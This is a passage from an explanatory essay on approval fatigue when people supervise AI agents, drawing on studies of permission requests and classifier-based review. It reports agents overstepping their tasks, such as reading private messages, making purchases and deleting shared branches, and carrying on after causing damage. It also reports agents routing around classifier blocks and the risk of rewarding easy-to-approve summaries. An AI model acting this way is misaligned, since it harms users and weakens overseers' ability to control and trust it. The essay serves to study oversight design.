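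Neither 64% nor 72% is a suitable target for developers, because Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. On ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, the safest share would probably be much lower. The model also makes fatigue depend only on the number of requests, so a reviewer would tire just as fast if every request were dangerous as if every request were harmless. It therefore represents overload but not the learned expectation that requests are harmless.

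Turan assumes that a completely exhausted reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions. Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early in a session, which suggests that the assumed catch rates are far too high. If real users start that low, the number of requests matters less than the model implies, because users have little attention to lose.

### Fewer requests and more approvals

One experiment found little support for the idea that fewer requests bring better scrutiny. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

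One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the group. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Asked about everything | Model chose what to ask | Users wrote rules |
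|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests that went beyond the task | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Share of those that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreaching actions blocked, by users or rules | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. The agent carried out 148 overreaching actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

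Users in both groups that received fewer requests approved more of the overreaching actions, even though a larger share of their requests deserved a refusal. If the hospital theories applied, these users should have scrutinized requests more closely. The third group's approval rate was 26 percentage points higher than the first group's, but the difference between the first two groups is small enough to be chance.

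The third group saw an overreaching action only if their rule was "ask". People who had chosen "never" had already blocked 31 such actions, including some of the ones they were most likely to refuse. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if participants had refused all 46 overreaching actions that their rules handled without asking, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, well above 40%.

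Yan's experiment can't show why. People who had written rules may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check. If so, they relied on the rules as a nurse relies on a silent monitor. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well someone is protected.

The experiment does not rule out fatigue over longer periods. Eighteen requests in about 11 minutes are unlikely to tire anyone, but a programmer may see hundreds in a day. Approving an overreaching action is also not always a mistake. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. But the third group also approved 74% of the requests to read private messages, compared with 35% in the first group.

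### Requests with more information

Fatigue is also unlikely to explain the mistakes in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), because each of the 80 participants made only 12 decisions. Half the requests were unsafe, often for a reason the request did not show. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so someone could read the whole request and still approve it.

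Each group of 20 people saw a different version of the requests:

| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, with the user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
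| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging the information better may also have helped, but after adjustment, its effect could have been anywhere from a 20-point reduction in unsafe approvals to a 4-point increase.

The fuller requests took about twice as long to answer and were more tiring. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes for the short version. People probably won't read requests like these from an agent that asks about everything, but they might if it asks only ten times a day. This is a better argument for asking less often than the claim that people automatically pay more attention to fewer requests. Participants may have been unusually suspicious because half of what they saw was unsafe.

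### Letting software review the actions

Anthropic responded to the problem by replacing most approval requests with automatic review, which it calls auto mode, and gives fatigue as one reason. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that human review becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or several run at once. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

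In auto mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those inside the project. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't affect its decision.

Anthropic reported that an early version of its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

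Most of the classifier's blocks could still be false, for the same reason that most alarms are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, these rates imply about five blocks per 1,000 actions, four of them needless. But the needless blocks go to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The user gets a request only if the agent chooses to ask, or if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The agent therefore handles most of the false alarms for the user, as the nurses in Nottingham did for the doctors.

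In the test with 1,053 people, humans caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while a later version of auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because users chose the mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when agents run for longer.

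The coding tool Cursor has taken a similar approach. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Some large customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that Cursor now interrupts people fairly rarely, but not how many harmful actions get through. Neither company's post reports whether users read the remaining requests more carefully, as the theory of approval fatigue predicts they would.

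### How requests differ from hospital alarms

Ignoring an approval request usually loses only time, because the agent waits, whereas a patient goes untreated when a nurse ignores an alarm. The danger with approval requests is that users will approve them without reading them. The action then goes ahead with apparent authority, and the record looks the same as if the user had read the request. Developers can use that approval to blame the user, which gives them a reason to make agents ask too often.

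A fast response is a good sign on a ward, but it can be a bad sign when someone is reviewing an agent's request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and tracking whether people disagree with the agent less over time. However, people may also refuse less often because the agent has improved.

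The two kinds of fatigue also differ in that nurses stop trusting the alarm, while users come to trust the agent. As agents improve, fewer requests deserve a refusal, so users have even less reason to read them and could become worse reviewers unless the developer also raises the threshold for asking. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that people lose the skills to step in as machines take over more of their work.

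Unlike a bedside monitor, an agent can group related actions into one request, explain why it wants to take them, and ask before taking irreversible ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions by agents and judged only 0.8% irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would pause about once every 125 actions.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds every change in a temporary layer until the user reviews them all together. It asks during the task only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. The other three cases would depend on the user's final review, so grouping the changes reduces the number of decisions but still requires someone to read the list.

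Developers can also measure rubber-stamping directly. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. This kind of test is harder in a hospital, where staff can't easily fake a cardiac arrest on a working ward. But planted errors add to the number of requests, and employers could misuse the results to monitor staff.

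Approvals may also affect an agent's later behaviour, whereas silencing a clinical monitor doesn't usually change how it behaves later. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on approvals, those given without reading the request could reward confident summaries that are easy to approve. They present no data showing that this has happened. Salerno and colleagues say that software that learns a user's preferences should not treat repeated approval as a wish to approve the same thing in future.

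### The case for asking often

Among the reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection that described whether the user could recover from the mistake, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. The threshold rule implies that if a ten-second request prevents the loss of a year's work, a great many needless requests may be worthwhile.

An agent that asks only about important actions must also know which ones are important. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of the code. The agent moved to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. An agent that misunderstands a task this way may also consider the action routine and not ask. In 68% of the damage reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

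People also disagree about what they want to approve. Turan had a language model take on three roles and label the same 125 actions in each. It called 87 safe in the most relaxed role and 45 in the cautious one. Real people may differ by more or less than that, but a single threshold will suit some users badly. A new user's agent also has no history from which to learn their preferences.

Asking for approval less often can let more dangerous actions through, because even an inattentive reviewer catches some. Suppose that software can pick out a small set of actions containing 60% of the dangerous ones. A user who reviews only that set and catches 17% of the dangerous actions in it, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, stops about 10% of all dangerous actions. If the agent asks about everything and the user's catch rate falls to 5%, asking less stops twice as many. But if the rate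 falls only to 13.6%, the testers' average, asking about everything stops slightly more.

Improving the requests could matter more than either choice. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, participants given the clearest information caught 76% of the dangerous actions. If users saw only the selected actions, with equally clear information, and did as well, they would catch about 45% of all dangerous actions. Users who rarely see an unsafe request would probably catch fewer. Even at 45%, more than half of the dangerous actions would need another safeguard, such as a classifier, a backup or blocking the agent's access to the most important files.
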